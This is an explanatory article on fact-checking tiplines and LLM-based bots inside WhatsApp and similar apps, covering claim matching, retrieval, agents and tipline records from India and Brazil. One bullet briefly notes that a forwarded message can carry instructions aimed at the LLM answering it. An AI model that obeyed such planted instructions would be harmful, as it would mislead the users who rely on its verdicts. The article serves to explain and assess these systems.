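# Fact-checking chatbots and tiplines inside messaging apps

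## What tiplines, fact-checking bots and AI assistants are

A fact-checking tipline is a phone number or account inside a messaging app to which people forward messages they doubt, called tips. The sender may get back a fact-check (a published finding on one specific claim, with a verdict and the evidence for it), a list of search results, or a few computer-generated sentences. Since late 2023, those sentences may come from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes answers to questions in ordinary language. These services run on WhatsApp, Telegram, LINE, Viber and Facebook Messenger. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, says it has three billion users. Shahi and Hale (2025), in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections*, put the number of users in India at over 400 million.

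### A rumour in a family group

During India's 2019 general election, a piece of misinformation on WhatsApp told people who found their names missing from the voter list at the polling booth to show an identity card, ask for a "challenge vote" under section 49A, and vote. It also promised a fresh poll at any booth with more than 14% "tender votes", and asked readers to share the message with as many groups and friends as they could. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, found that it was the largest cluster of election claims at the tipline they studied, where people submitted it 2,121 times in 213 versions and five languages.

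Suppose an uncle posts a message in a family group. His phone encrypts the text before sending it, and only the group members' phones hold the keys to decrypt it. WhatsApp's servers carry the message, but according to WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption*, nobody outside the chat, including the company, can read, hear or share it. This is called end-to-end encryption, and WhatsApp finished adding it to the app in 2016. When a cousin forwards the message to a college group, the cousin's phone encrypts it again for that group's members.

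No copy ever appears on a public page. In 2018, by contrast, fact-checkers in Brazil could cut a false Facebook post's future reach in the news feed by up to 80% by flagging it, according to Poynter (2018), a journalism institute in Florida. A WhatsApp group has no feed that the company could rank and no public post that a fact-checker could label.

Each message does carry a hidden counter that goes up with every forward, though, according to WABetaInfo, a site that follows changes to WhatsApp. The counter doesn't record the author or the previous sender. Meta says the app marks a message "Forwarded many times" once it has passed through a chain of five or more chats. WhatsApp also tested a cap on forwarding (WhatsApp, 2018), and from January 2019 it limited all users to forwarding a message to five chats at once. In April 2020 it cut this to one chat at a time for highly forwarded messages,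 and reported that its earlier limits had reduced forwards worldwide by 25%.

These limits and labels slow the spread of messages without checking whether they are true, so a prayer, a joke and a false voting instruction all get the same double arrow. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 political groups in Brazil that anyone could join. They found that users could easily get round the limits, and that 59% of the duplicated content that should have carried the "many times" label did not.

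One recent feature does put a warning on messages because of what they contain. In August, Meta (2026) began a limited test of Scam Alert, an optional model that runs on the user's phone and compares incoming messages with known patterns of fraud. No message content leaves the phone for this purpose. But Scam Alert looks only at messages from people who are not in the user's contacts, so it would skip a false claim forwarded by a relative in that list. It is also designed to recognise how scammers write, and cannot be used to check a claim about who may vote in India. Kazemi and colleagues discuss a design in which the phone would compare each message with a list of known falsehoods. They estimate that it could catch up to 40% of the misinformation shared in public groups. WhatsApp counts "client-side scanning", at least when governments demand it, among the bad ideas that weaken privacy.

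That leaves the family, and families tend to keep quiet. RSIS's *Curbing Falsehoods on WhatsApp and Telegram* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, describes people who censor themselves in close-knit groups to avoid a quarrel, and cites research that people more readily believe misinformation from friends and relatives. (One of its two writers checks facts for a Singapore service that it recommends as a remedy, so the remedy deserves more caution than the diagnosis.)

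A tipline receives a group message when a member chooses to forward it. The app handles the forward like any other chat message, so the encryption is unchanged. Kazemi and colleagues therefore describe tiplines as opt-in and privacy-preserving. The operator receives the text and the phone number of the person who forwarded it, but learns nothing about the original author because a forward carries no record of who wrote it.

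Operators see only the messages that someone doubted enough to send. These tips are not a representative sample of what circulates on WhatsApp, and *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (2024) points out that no one can draw such a sample. The answer also goes only to the cousin, so the uncle's message stays uncorrected in the family group unless the cousin posts the reply there.

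### Who decides whether the claim is true

These services look much alike to users, who forward a message in a chat and get a reply. They differ in who decides the verdict, and the difference is clearest when a claim is so new that nobody has checked it.

At a human-staffed tipline, a person decides how to rate each claim. During the 2021 state elections in India, six fact-checking organisations in a consortium named Ekta each ran one on WhatsApp. According to Shahi and Hale, fact-checkers looked for evidence in credible sources such as government portals, academics and doctors, then rated the claim, using "inconclusive" or "out of scope" if the sources did not settle it. Software can return an existing fact-check at once, but a new claim generally took a couple of days. GADMO's *WhatsApp Service*, a set of German-language tiplines, also warns users about delays, and it declines to check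 opinions or speculation about the future. A human tipline can therefore find out something new about the challenge vote, for example by ringing election officials, but a voter who asks from the queue at the booth will probably hear back too late.

A menu or keyword bot only returns fact-checks that people have already written. In May 2020 the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), the field's main professional body, launched one on WhatsApp for claims about COVID-19. Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, reported that a user sends the word "hi" and gets a short numbered menu with options to search existing fact-checks, read the latest ones or find the nearest fact-checking organisation. If nobody has checked the claim, the search returns nothing or a fact-check of a different claim, and the most useful remaining option is to look up a fact-checking organisation.

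An archive-based bot also relies on verdicts that people reached earlier, but an LLM writes the reply. The Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos has run its bot Fátima this way since late 2023, and Malaysia's government has a similar bot, AIFA. Users can ask in everyday words, and the software looks for related fact-checks for the model to draw on. The model then has to decide whether the forwarded message makes the same claim as an item in the archive, and how to word the finding. If the archive has nothing on the challenge vote, the bot should say so, but the model may instead give a confident answer based on a fact-check of a related rumour about voter lists, or fill the gap from its training data.

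An open-web assistant generates a verdict from its training and live web search. One example is Meta AI, which users can reach through WhatsApp's search and messaging features, according to *What is WhatsApp?* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. It can answer a question about the challenge vote in seconds, even if no fact-checker has looked at the claim. The answer may well be right if the relevant election rules are online, but if only the rumour is online, the assistant has little evidence to draw on and may sound just as confident.

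AFP's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reported that during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan, social media users asked an AI chatbot to verify claims and got more falsehoods. A news report can show that this happens but not how often, and models have changed a good deal since.

A person with a brand-new rumour can get a verdict from a human tipline, which will gather evidence and take days, or from an open-web assistant, which will answer immediately. Much of the argument for letting an LLM decide is about this difference in speed, while much of the argument against it is about how faster answers affect the evidence behind a verdict.

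Many services combine these types. *Lead Stories Launches Fact Checking Tipline on WhatsApp* (Schenk, 2024) describes an American tipline that automatically searches for a matching fact-check and also passes the tip to reporters. In Singapore, CheckMate has volunteers vote on each tip and uses generative AI to help write the replies. For services like these, it is useful to find out which part of the reply a person has seen before it goes out.

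### From Messenger bots to assistants inside the app

Early fact-checking bots were deliberately simple. In 2017 Les Décodeurs, the fact-checking section of the French newspaper *Le Monde*, put one on Facebook Messenger. Samuel Laurent, who ran the section, said in Digiday's *Le Monde identifies 600 unreliable websites in fake-news crackdown* that the team did not want it "too sophisticated, or it will seem deceptive". Users typed a few words about a story, and the bot answered if the journalists had already confirmed or denied it. By November it covered about 160 hoaxes and had a few hundred users a week, according to Nieman Lab's *After a rocky reception, Le Monde's Décodex is almost a year into* (2017).

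Agência Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking agency, modelled its Messenger bot, Lupe!, on the French one and planned to launch it in August 2018, ahead of the presidential election. Lupe! searched Lupa's archive of fact-checks for a user's keywords. Aos Fatos, another Brazilian fact-checker, launched the original Fátima that summer on Twitter, where it replied automatically to people who shared links that its staff had already debunked. People asked why it did not work on WhatsApp, by then a main source of misinformation for Brazilians. WhatsApp did not support such a bot, and Aos Fatos's director, Tai Nalon, told Poynter that the app was "still a black box".

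By April 2018, staff at Chequeado in Argentina, Boatos.org in Brazil, Africa Check, and La Silla Vacía in Colombia were already answering tips about suspected hoaxes on WhatsApp (Poynter, 2018). Only two people could work on an account at the same time, one on a phone and one on a computer, which limited how many tips they could handle. The WhatsApp Business API, a paid interface through which organisations run automated accounts, removed that limit. In August 2018, Comprova, a coalition of 24 Brazilian newsrooms, became the first project to use it for debunking. The first official WhatsApp tipline, Checkpoint, opened in India in early 2019, and by the end of that year several Indian organisations had opened year-round tiplines.

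Checkpoint ran on Check, software from the technology non-profit Meedan. Check groups messages that make the same claim and sends a finished fact-check to everyone who asked about it. A bot explains the service to new users, connects them to a human editor and filters out messages that contain nothing to check. From October 2019, the news agency AFP (in Brazil and India), Africa Check, BOOM and India Today used a version built for the Business API. Meedan reported that by June 2020 these organizations had received more than 180,000 submissions in four languages and produced nearly 5,700 fact-checks.

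Meedan also employs several of the researchers who study tiplines, including Scott Hale, who co-authored both Indian studies above. This gives them access to records nobody else has and a stake in the results.

On LINE, which is popular in Taiwan and Japan, people send tips to one official account, whereas on WhatsApp each fact-checking organisation has its own number (*How can we combat online misinformation?*, 2022). Meta's directory of those numbers lists 11 organisations in India, six in Brazil, two in Nigeria and one in South Africa. It lists none in Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan or Venezuela, where people rely on services outside the directory.

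The IFCN connects many of these organisations. It began at Poynter in 2015, and its members commit to a code of principles on nonpartisan and transparent work, according to its *Signatory Benefits*. The International Fact-Checking Network (2026) surveyed its signatories in February 2026 and received replies from 141 organisations in 71 countries. These were 77.5% of all signatories, which implies a total of about 182.

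LLMs entered this work in late 2023. In 2024 the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) and Meta opened a Poynter-run fund of $300,000 for fact-checkers on WhatsApp. The IFCN (2024) listed the use of generative AI to speed up their work there among its priorities for applicants. Meta had funded the field from early on. Facebook gave R$250,000 (about $75,000) for Lupe!, and WhatsApp and Facebook supported Meedan's 2020 study. During 2024 and 2025 general-purpose assistants were added to the messaging apps, so Meta now helps to fund the tiplines and also offers a free assistant in the same app that will answer the same questions.

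Meedan's *Check* served 143,631 people in 2025 through 58 tiplines in 34 languages and dialects. Even if all of those people used WhatsApp, they would be about one in 21,000 of the app's users.

### Four questions for the evidence

How far an LLM should decide whether a claim is true depends on four things, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

- **Is it accurate?** For a bot this usually means asking how often its verdict agrees with that of professional fact-checkers, and what it does with claims they have not reached.
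- **Do people trust it rightly?** A good service leads users to believe true claims more than false ones. A persuasive service that is sometimes wrong can do the opposite.
- **Whom does it reach, and in which languages?** The challenge-vote rumour came to one Indian tipline in five languages. A bot that handles only English, or only people who already doubt what they read, leaves much of the family group where it was.
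- **Can someone abuse it?** A tipline has to accept messages from strangers, and some of those strangers write the rumours. With an LLM on the other end, a forwarded message can contain instructions to the model as well as a claim.

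## How a bot turns a forwarded message into an answer

Fact-checking bots follow much the same steps in much the same order, whether the reply takes two seconds or two days. The software receives the message, extracts the text, drops anything nobody can check, looks for an earlier fact-check of the same claim, and then either answers or hands the message to a person. Each step works only with what the previous step passed on, so an early mistake usually carries through to the end. CheckMate, a Singapore service in which volunteers vote on tips, has published its code, and *checkMate*, the repository of bettersg, the volunteer group behind the service, documents the whole process.

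### Receiving and sorting the message

When the cousin forwards the uncle's message, WhatsApp sends the operator's server an automatic notification that marks the message as forwarded. Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform* documentation lists one marker for messages forwarded up to five times and another for those forwarded more often. An operator could use the markers to check fast-spreading rumours first. CheckMate stores both markers but does not use them yet.

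CheckMate's server confirms that the notification came from its own WhatsApp account, then separates messages to check from other actions, such as a tap on a menu button. If the message is a picture, optical character recognition (OCR) software extracts the text from it. A voice note needs speech recognition to turn it into text.

The next step is filtering, because many tips contain nothing to check. Shahi and Hale count a tip as a claim only if it makes a statement worth fact-checking. In CheckMate, a machine-learning service assigns each text a category and picks out trivial messages. CheckMate also has a stock reply for messages that the software automatically classifies as irrelevant.

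People often disagree about whether a message contains a claim. For *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking*, Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues (2021) asked three annotators in each of five languages to mark whether about 1,000 items, mostly WhatsApp messages and fact-check headlines, contained a "claim-like statement". A majority saw one in 69% of the Malayalam items and 21% of the Tamil ones. Agreement was 0.30 among the Bengali speakers and about 0.6 in the other groups, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter trained on labels like these will sometimes drop a real claim. The person who forwarded it is then told there is nothing to check, and a fact-checker may never see the message.

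Some questions, such as "When do the polls close?", contain no claim but still deserve an answer. A tipline for rumours sets them aside, while a bot that uses an LLM can try to answer them from its archive.

### Finding an earlier fact-check

Claim matching means deciding whether a new message makes the same claim as one that somebody has already checked. *Towards a common definition of claim matching* (2021), from the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, sets a strict test, under which two claims match if no possible state of the world makes one true and the other false. "Boris Johnson stated that inflation fell to 2%" and the same sentence about Emmanuel Macron fail this test, although they differ only in the name.

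A message is easiest to match when it arrives again unchanged. CheckMate computes a hash of each text, a short fingerprint that is identical for identical texts, and looks it up in its database. But people retype rumours, translate them or add a line at the top, and any of these changes the hash.

For those messages the bot needs a measure of similarity in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, typically several hundred or more, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the bot measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

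cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction, u·v, multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom divides that sum by the lengths of the two arrows, so only their direction affects the score. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The operator picks a threshold, and any fact-check that scores above it counts as a match.

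Take an invented case with lists of only three numbers. The uncle forwards a message in Hindi saying that the deadline for joining the voter list has moved to the 30th, and the model gives it the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). The archive holds two fact-checks in English. Fact-check A, at (0.8, 0.6, 0), confirms the new deadline. Fact-check B, at (0, 0.6, 0.8), deals with a rumour about voting machines. All three arrows have length 1, so the division changes nothing:

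- Forward and A: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
- Forward and B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

With a threshold of 0.85 the bot returns A. The cousin, who has not registered yet, learns that there is still time.

The bot may also compare the forward with fact-check C, which the same newsroom wrote about the same claim before an election five years ago. The authorities had not moved the deadline that year, so the verdict was "False". C's embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0.2), almost the same as the forward's. The numerator is 0.36 + 0.64 + 0 = 1 and the length of C is √1.04, or about 1.02, so the similarity is about 0.98. C passes the threshold and scores higher than A, so a bot that sends its best match sends C.

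The cousin sees a professional fact-check marked "False", decides it is too late to register, and loses the chance to vote. The cousin may also post the verdict in the family group to correct the uncle, who was right. Nothing in the reply looks wrong, because every sentence of the fact-check was accurate when it was published.

Raising the threshold does not help here, because any threshold low enough to let A through also lets C through. Full Fact notes that "inflation is 2.5%" had been true in Britain in five months of the previous ten years, and a model that compares wording will give the claim the same score whichever month it refers to. The bot can print the date of the fact-check so that an attentive user may notice a mismatch. Alternatively, a person or an LLM can read both texts and decide whether they concern the same event.

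For ordinary near-matches, the threshold trades one kind of error for another. Raising it reduces wrong matches, which give users a verdict, under a fact-checker's name, on a claim they never asked about. It also increases missed matches, which leave users waiting and can lead fact-checkers to repeat a colleague's work. In 2020, according to Meedan, its Check software let each organisation set its own threshold between 0% and 100%, for text and for images.

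Matching is also difficult because there are so many pairs to compare. Each day, Full Fact compared 40 to 80 recent fact-checks with up to 100,000 sentences from the media and expected only a few true matches. That is as many as eight million pairs, so a matcher that wrongly accepted one pair in 100,000 would still raise up to 80 false alarms a day.

### The 2021 study and what has improved since

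Kazemi and colleagues, several of them at Meedan, made an early attempt to match claims from real tipline messages in languages other than English. They drew on 37,823 different texts from the 2019 Indian election tipline, messages from later tiplines and more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups, and roughly 150,000 fact-checks. They labelled 2,343 pairs of texts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Tamil. Because random pairs almost never match, they chose mostly pairs that earlier models had scored as fairly similar.

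Existing models were weaker in the smaller languages, so the team trained its own. It took a good English model as the "teacher" and a multilingual model as the "student", and fed them sentences with their translations. For an English sentence s and its translation t, with T for the teacher's embedding and S for the student's, the training minimised the average of

(T(s) − S(s))² + (T(s) − S(t))²

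This pulls the student's embeddings of both sentences towards the same point, so a Tamil sentence and its English translation end up close together.

The table gives the best F1 scores for the new model and for LaBSE, a multilingual model from Google, when a threshold alone decided whether each pair matched. F1 combines precision (P, the share of returned matches that are right) and recall (R, the share of true matches found) as 2PR / (P + R). A perfect score is 1.

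| Language | New model | Its best threshold | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Hindi | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Malayalam | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Bengali | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Tamil | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| All five together | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

The best threshold ranged from 0.78 to 0.96 across the five languages, so a single setting would miss matches in English while accepting wrong ones in Tamil. These numbers are rough, because only about 33 of the 298 Tamil pairs were true matches and most of the scores varied by 0.1 to 0.2 between test runs.

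Of the 89 pairs the new model got wrong, 65 were missed matches and 24 were incorrect matches. In 16 of those 24, the two texts shared some claims but not others. This is awkward for a tipline because a long forward may mix a false statement with two true ones, and a "False" rating on the first will seem to apply to all three.

Over 12 fact-checking organisations used the resulting system. It grouped messages automatically when their similarity was above 0.95 and offered less similar pairs to staff, who confirmed or rejected them. In the voter-list example, both A and C would exceed even the 0.95 threshold.

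The models have since improved. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026), in *Claim2Vec*, compared 14 multilingual models on sorting checked claims into groups that one fact-check could answer, with scores from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect grouping). On 1,171 claims in 36 languages, LaBSE scored 0.46 and BGE-M3, a newer model built for search, scored 0.64. Their own model, Claim2Vec, which is BGE-M3 trained further on 28,000 pairs of matching claims, scored 0.76. The comparison leaves out the Indian model of 2021, which had already beaten LaBSE, so progress on Indian languages is probably smaller than these scores suggest.

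Claim2Vec's lead shrank on the largest set, 42,400 claims in 64 languages, where it scored 0.63 against 0.61 for BGE-M3 and 0.51 for LaBSE. It still split claims that belonged together 6,383 times and merged claims that did not belong together 3,258 times. In Tamil, Sinhala and Thai the errors were mainly wrong merges, which would send a user the verdict on a different claim. The test also used one-sentence claims written by fact-checkers and assumed that each made a single factual statement, but a message forwarded in a family group rarely makes just one.

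Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025) ran a competition, *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, on a task closer to a bot's, in which systems searched a large archive for the fact-check that matched a given social media post. The best system had the right fact-check among its first ten results for 96% of posts when post and fact-check shared a language, and for 86% when the archive mixed languages. Keyword search on English translations reached 81% and 60%. Teams that translated everything into English did about as well as teams that used a multilingual model on the original texts.

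Ten results suit a fact-checker who will read through them, but a bot that sends one reply needs the right one at the top. Every post in the competition had a match in the archive, so the scores do not measure whether a system can recognise when there is no match. One of the best teams, TIFIN India, used an embedding model to pick 50 candidates and an LLM to rank them. A bot could do the same, so that an LLM reads the dates on A and C.

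Matching messages to fact-checks is harder in languages with less text online. *AfrIFact* (2026), a test set in ten African languages and English, found that even the best embedding models could not reliably search across languages, and that health documents were harder to find than news or cultural ones. *MultiMind at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) cites a test of seven LLMs on claim matching in 20 languages, in which the models performed poorly in the smaller languages and did notably better after translation into English. But translation can introduce a wrong name or date, which then goes into the search.

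### Answering, queueing and coming back later

If the bot finds a match with a finished verdict, it can reply at once. In *Check uses automation to improve fact-checking during elections*, a member of one fact-checking team said staff had previously copied and pasted every finding to individual users, which limited how many claims they could check. Group replies, which Meedan's Check piloted during India's 2019 election, removed that work, but one wrong grouping sends the same wrong reply to everyone in the group.

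When CheckMate finds no match, it creates a new record, passes it to its AI agents and notifies every active volunteer. Each voter picks a category such as "scam", "spam" or "legitimate", and gives factual claims a truth score from 1 to 5. The software counts the votes and treats the message as assessed once they pass set thresholds. A checker in the database can be a human or an AI, and bettersg says all votes count equally for now, so an AI agent's influence on a verdict depends on how many volunteers vote.

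An LLM then writes a "rationalisation", which explains why the message might have received its category. The LLM writes it after the volunteers vote, so it may give convincing reasons that no volunteer had.

WhatsApp limits how long an organisation has to reply. According to Meta's *Service messages*, a user's message opens a 24-hour window for the organisation to reply freely, and each further message from the user restarts the clock. After that, the organisation can send only templates pre-approved by Meta. CheckMate checks every 20 minutes for users who should get an interim reply, and it forces a final reply after 23 hours, just before the window closes. It reminds volunteers only when a vote has been outstanding for more than 72 hours, more than two days after the original window has closed.

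The Indian tiplines of 2021 took a couple of days to check new claims, so under these rules their findings would arrive after the window had closed. The operator can still notify the user with a template, such as one that says the fact-check is ready and invites a reply, and a reply opens a new window. By then the rumour will have been in the family group for two days, and a user who has lost interest will not reply.

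### An LLM that answers from an archive

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds relevant documents and an LLM then writes an answer from them. Much as in claim matching, the software turns the user's question into an embedding and finds the closest passages in the archive. It then gives them to the model with the question and instructions on how to answer. The user gets a few sentences written for that question, whereas older bots sent a stored reply or a link.

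The first version of Fátima, the Aos Fatos bot in Brazil, searched the site's archive by keyword and returned links, as Horsbrugh describes in *Aos Fatos using GenAI to surface verified information audiences need*. The new version answers in its own words and lists its sources. Meedan now sells a general tool of this kind, Suwali, which it launched in April 2026 in English, Spanish, French and Hindi. Meedan's *Introducing Suwali to the world* (2026) presents it as the next step after Check. The Quint, an Indian news site, runs a bot built with Meedan that draws on about 200 recent stories, takes text in English and Hindi, and alerts journalists when it finds no answer. The Quint has kept its older tipline open for suspicious messages and links.

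Al Manassa (2026), an Egyptian outlet that is testing Suwali, describes restricting a bot to an organisation's own archive as a way to prevent invented answers. The restriction removes one source of them, but the model still has to pick the right item and read it correctly, and errors occur at several points.

A search may find nothing relevant because the archive has no match or because the search missed it. In early tests of Fátima, Aos Fatos counted 6% of answers as insufficient, meaning the bot failed to give information that was in the database. Users can't tell the two cases apart, so the safest response is to admit that there is no answer and offer another route. Malaysia's AIFA suggests credible sources, according to Free Malaysia Today (2025). Verify, a Syrian fact-checking platform, built a WhatsApp bot that searches its Arabic archive and then an approved list of outlets such as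 Reuters, before finally transferring the user to a human fact-checker (JournalismAI's *Verify*).

The search may also find the wrong item, like fact-check C. With RAG, an LLM processes the retrieved passage and may detect that it concerns another election, which cosine similarity cannot do. But if the LLM misses the date, it will rewrite the old finding as a new answer, without the headline and layout that might have alerted the cousin to the mistake.

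The model can give a wrong answer even when the software retrieves the right fact-check. Fact-checks repeat the false claim, often at length, before they refute it. If the software splits articles into passages and retrieves only the opening one, the model may receive the rumour without the verdict. It can also easily reduce a rating such as "partly false" to a yes or a no.

A claim may be newer than everything in the archive. The closest older item can then look like an answer, especially for rumours that return at every election. Aos Fatos covers some topics only rarely, so its bot shows the publication dates of the material it used. AIFA has a related weakness. Its knowledge comes from official government sources such as the Sebenarnya.my site, so its archive may hold only the government's side of a rumour about the government.

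### An agent that searches the web

An agent is an LLM that chooses and uses tools over several steps before it answers. For the voter-list message, it might search for the new deadline, open the election authority's site, find last year's notice, search again with the current year, and stop once it judges that it has enough evidence. CheckMate's agents can use an automated web browser and vote through the same system as the volunteers. An open-web assistant sends the model's verdict directly to the user.

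An agent can draw on much more evidence than an archive-based bot, but nobody has vetted most of it. When a search finds nothing, the model may still guess. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, gave GPT-4 the results of a Google search for each of 697 claims from news stories that an LLM had made up. With these results, GPT-4 declined to judge far fewer claims and gave both more right verdicts and more wrong ones, so a drop in "don't know" answers can hide a rise in wrong ones. It still tended to give a verdict when the search found nothing. The study used 2024 models and a single search with no follow-up, so its rates are weak evidence about current agents.

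The agent may also find the wrong page, or many copies of it. A model that does not trace sites back to their origin can mistake twenty sites repeating one rumour for twenty separate sources. Early mistakes also affect later steps. If the agent thinks the message is about a different state's election, every later search will be about that state, and the final answer may cite real official pages for the wrong state. The agent may also misread a page, for example by treating a quotation as the article's own view or satire as news.

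The hardest claims to check are those newer than every source. In the first hours after an event, a search can fail to distinguish a true report from an invented one, because neither has any coverage. Yao and colleagues found that the models did worse on local stories and changing events than on national news and stable facts. An agent with only a search tool cannot phone the election office as a fact-checker can, so it has to wait until somebody publishes the answer. The effect of poor evidence across languages has had little study, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (November 2026) described it as unexamined for systems that predict verdicts.

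### Pictures, voice notes and video

Much of the above assumes text. When CheckMate receives an image, it first hashes it and looks for the same image in its database. If it finds no match, it runs OCR, turns the extracted words into an embedding and searches by similarity. The OCR step also tries to tell whether the image shows a conversation, an email or a letter, and to extract the sender's name. This works well for screenshots, where the claim is in the words. The Quint's bot doesn't accept images, and CheckMate's records allow only text and images.

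Peng and colleagues report that roughly 15% of the links between posts and fact-checks in their data depend on something visible in an image or video, so no system that reads only text could find them.

A real photograph with a false caption is the case that most easily defeats a matcher. For example, a message might present a photograph of a 2013 flood as this week's flood. A fact-checker would find no signs of editing, because the picture is genuine and only its pairing with the caption is false. MediaReview, a scheme for labelling fact-checks of images and video, has a rating for this called "Missing Context". For captioned images, *New Media Types* defines it as an unaltered image presented inaccurately so as to mislead. The same document allows an image with text on it to be rated "Original" even when the text makes false claims, because that rating concerns only whether someone has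 manipulated the image.

A bot that compares only pictures will therefore return "False" for a true message that uses the same photograph with the correct date. It will find no match if somebody puts the false caption on a different photograph. The bot has to compare the caption too, and CheckMate's database stores a separate hash for it. An LLM that can interpret images may describe the flooded street in detail, but it can't tell the year from the picture. To establish the year, a person or an agent has to find an earlier copy of the photograph, usually with a reverse image search.

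The bot uses speech recognition to turn a voice note into text. Names and numbers often decide whether a claim is true, but the software can easily get them wrong if the recording is noisy or the speaker uses a regional dialect. The transcript also leaves out the sound of the voice, so if the claim is that a certain minister made the recording, even a perfect transcript gives the bot no evidence about who spoke.

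To check a video, the bot can transcribe the soundtrack, read any on-screen text and compare selected frames with known images. But a clip can still mislead by leaving something out. If an editor cuts the last sentence of a genuine speech, the remaining frames all match the original, so the bot needs the full recording to detect the cut.

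## What tipline message records show

For every tip, the operator's records include the message, the time it arrived, an identifier for the sender and, if somebody checked it, a link to the fact-check. Operators in India, Brazil and Taiwan have given researchers such records with the phone numbers removed. The records show what people wanted checked, in which languages, and how long an answer took, but not whether the sender believed the answer. They also leave out the far larger number of people who read the same rumour and never sent it to a tipline.

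### A research project that looked like a helpline

The challenge-vote rumour came to Checkpoint, a tipline that WhatsApp announced on 2 April 2019, nine days before India began voting. Proto, an Indian media-training start-up, ran it with Meedan's software. WhatsApp commissioned the project and gave technical help.

Much of the press presented Checkpoint as a service for voters. Its publicity encouraged this view by promising that a "verification center" would tell users whether a rumour was true, false, misleading, disputed or out of scope. But Poynter reported that Checkpoint's website described its main purpose as "to gather data for research, and not a helpline" that could answer everyone. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter who sent several messages had heard nothing after 30 hours. Gadgets 360, an Indian technology site, sent links and photographs and got only automatic acknowledgements.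 WhatsApp told Gadgets 360 that it had been open about the research purpose from the beginning, and its announcement did call Checkpoint a research project. But Jency Jacob, managing editor of the fact-checking site BOOM, had left a presentation by Proto thinking that fact-checkers would receive the queries.

The researchers who later analysed the Checkpoint records had the tips but not the replies, so their data are good evidence of demand but can't show whether the tipline helped its users.

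### What reached the tipline, and how early

WhatsApp soon announced that Checkpoint had received more than 75,000 claims in five languages, according to Inc42's *Election messages dominate WhatsApp tip line requests*. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, the peer-reviewed version of the study by Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022), reports 157,995 messages over four months. Removing exact duplicates left 82,676: 37,823 texts, 34,655 images and 10,198 links.

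The team compared these tips with about 669,000 texts and 1.3 million images from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics, which anyone with the link could join. Checkpoint had received about a tenth as many messages as the groups, but 67% of the images and 23% of the texts shared more than 100 times in the groups had also reached the tipline. By contrast, only 12 of 119 text claims shared that often in the groups matched a published fact-check by an Indian organisation. The team suspects that fact-checkers mostly look for rumours on open platforms such as Facebook and Twitter, and so miss what spreads inside WhatsApp.

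Popular images also tended to reach Checkpoint early. Of the 10% of images shared most in the public groups, about 80% reached Checkpoint before they appeared in any of the groups. Of all images found in both places, only about half did, and roughly 10% had been in the groups for over a month before anyone sent them to Checkpoint. The images that reached Checkpoint first had probably already circulated in private chats or in public groups that nobody was monitoring.

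An early tip is only useful if a fact-check follows quickly. For a typical text claim, half of all submissions arrived within five hours and 90% within 128 hours. Among items that appeared in both the tipline and the public groups, 38.9% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the groups came after the first tip. The estimate that a warning system on the phone could catch up to 40% of misinformation in public groups appears to be based on these figures. If so, it assumes that a verdict exists as soon as the first tip arrives. The 38.9% is also hard to reconcile with the 80%, because if the most popular images usually reached the tipline first, most of their shares should have come afterwards.

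Public political groups are an imperfect stand-in for private family chats. Of the 23,597 sets of similar images that people sent to Checkpoint, only 5,811 (25%) matched anything in the public groups. Many of the rest presumably came from private chats, which researchers have almost no other way to observe.

### Messages with nothing to check

An Indian journalist with fact-checking experience reviewed the 559 largest sets of similar texts from Checkpoint, those with at least five different wordings. The journalist found a checkable claim in 257 of them (46%). Another 114 were advertising or spam, and 177 were about the tipline itself, with people following up on an earlier tip, asking how the service worked or requesting fact-checks in another language. In the remaining 11, the software had wrongly grouped different claims.

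These counts don't establish the team's conclusion that most of what people sent contained checkable claims. The 257 sets contain 2,536 of about 6,900 different texts, or 37%. Counting duplicates could change that share, since people sent those 2,536 texts 9,604 times, but the paper has no matching total for the spam. The journalist also saw none of the smaller sets, which held more than 80% of the different texts.

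Meedan's *What spreads on WhatsApp* covers the most requested texts and images on six Indian and two Brazilian tiplines between 1 April and 15 May 2021. Some of these viral messages were true, and others could not be checked because they were emotional appeals, propaganda or opinion. In the Brazilian records from 2022, the largest set of messages was 858 notes thanking the fact-checkers.

### Six Indian tiplines in 2021

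The Ekta records include verdicts, which the Checkpoint data lack. Shahi and Hale obtained tips from March to May 2021, when elections in four states and one union territory coincided with India's deadly second wave of COVID-19. They began with 950 texts that the six organisations had fact-checked, removed very short messages, and kept the three languages with more than 100 checked claims each. This left 580 claims from 451 people.

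| | English | Hindi | Telugu | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 271 | 199 | 110 | 580 |
| False | 58 | 26 | 21 | 105 |
| Partly false | 16 | 10 | 7 | 33 |
| True | 23 | 16 | 19 | 58 |
| No verdict | 174 | 147 | 63 | 384 |
| Average days to a fact-check, as published | 2.15 | 2.98 | 3.2 | 2.92 |

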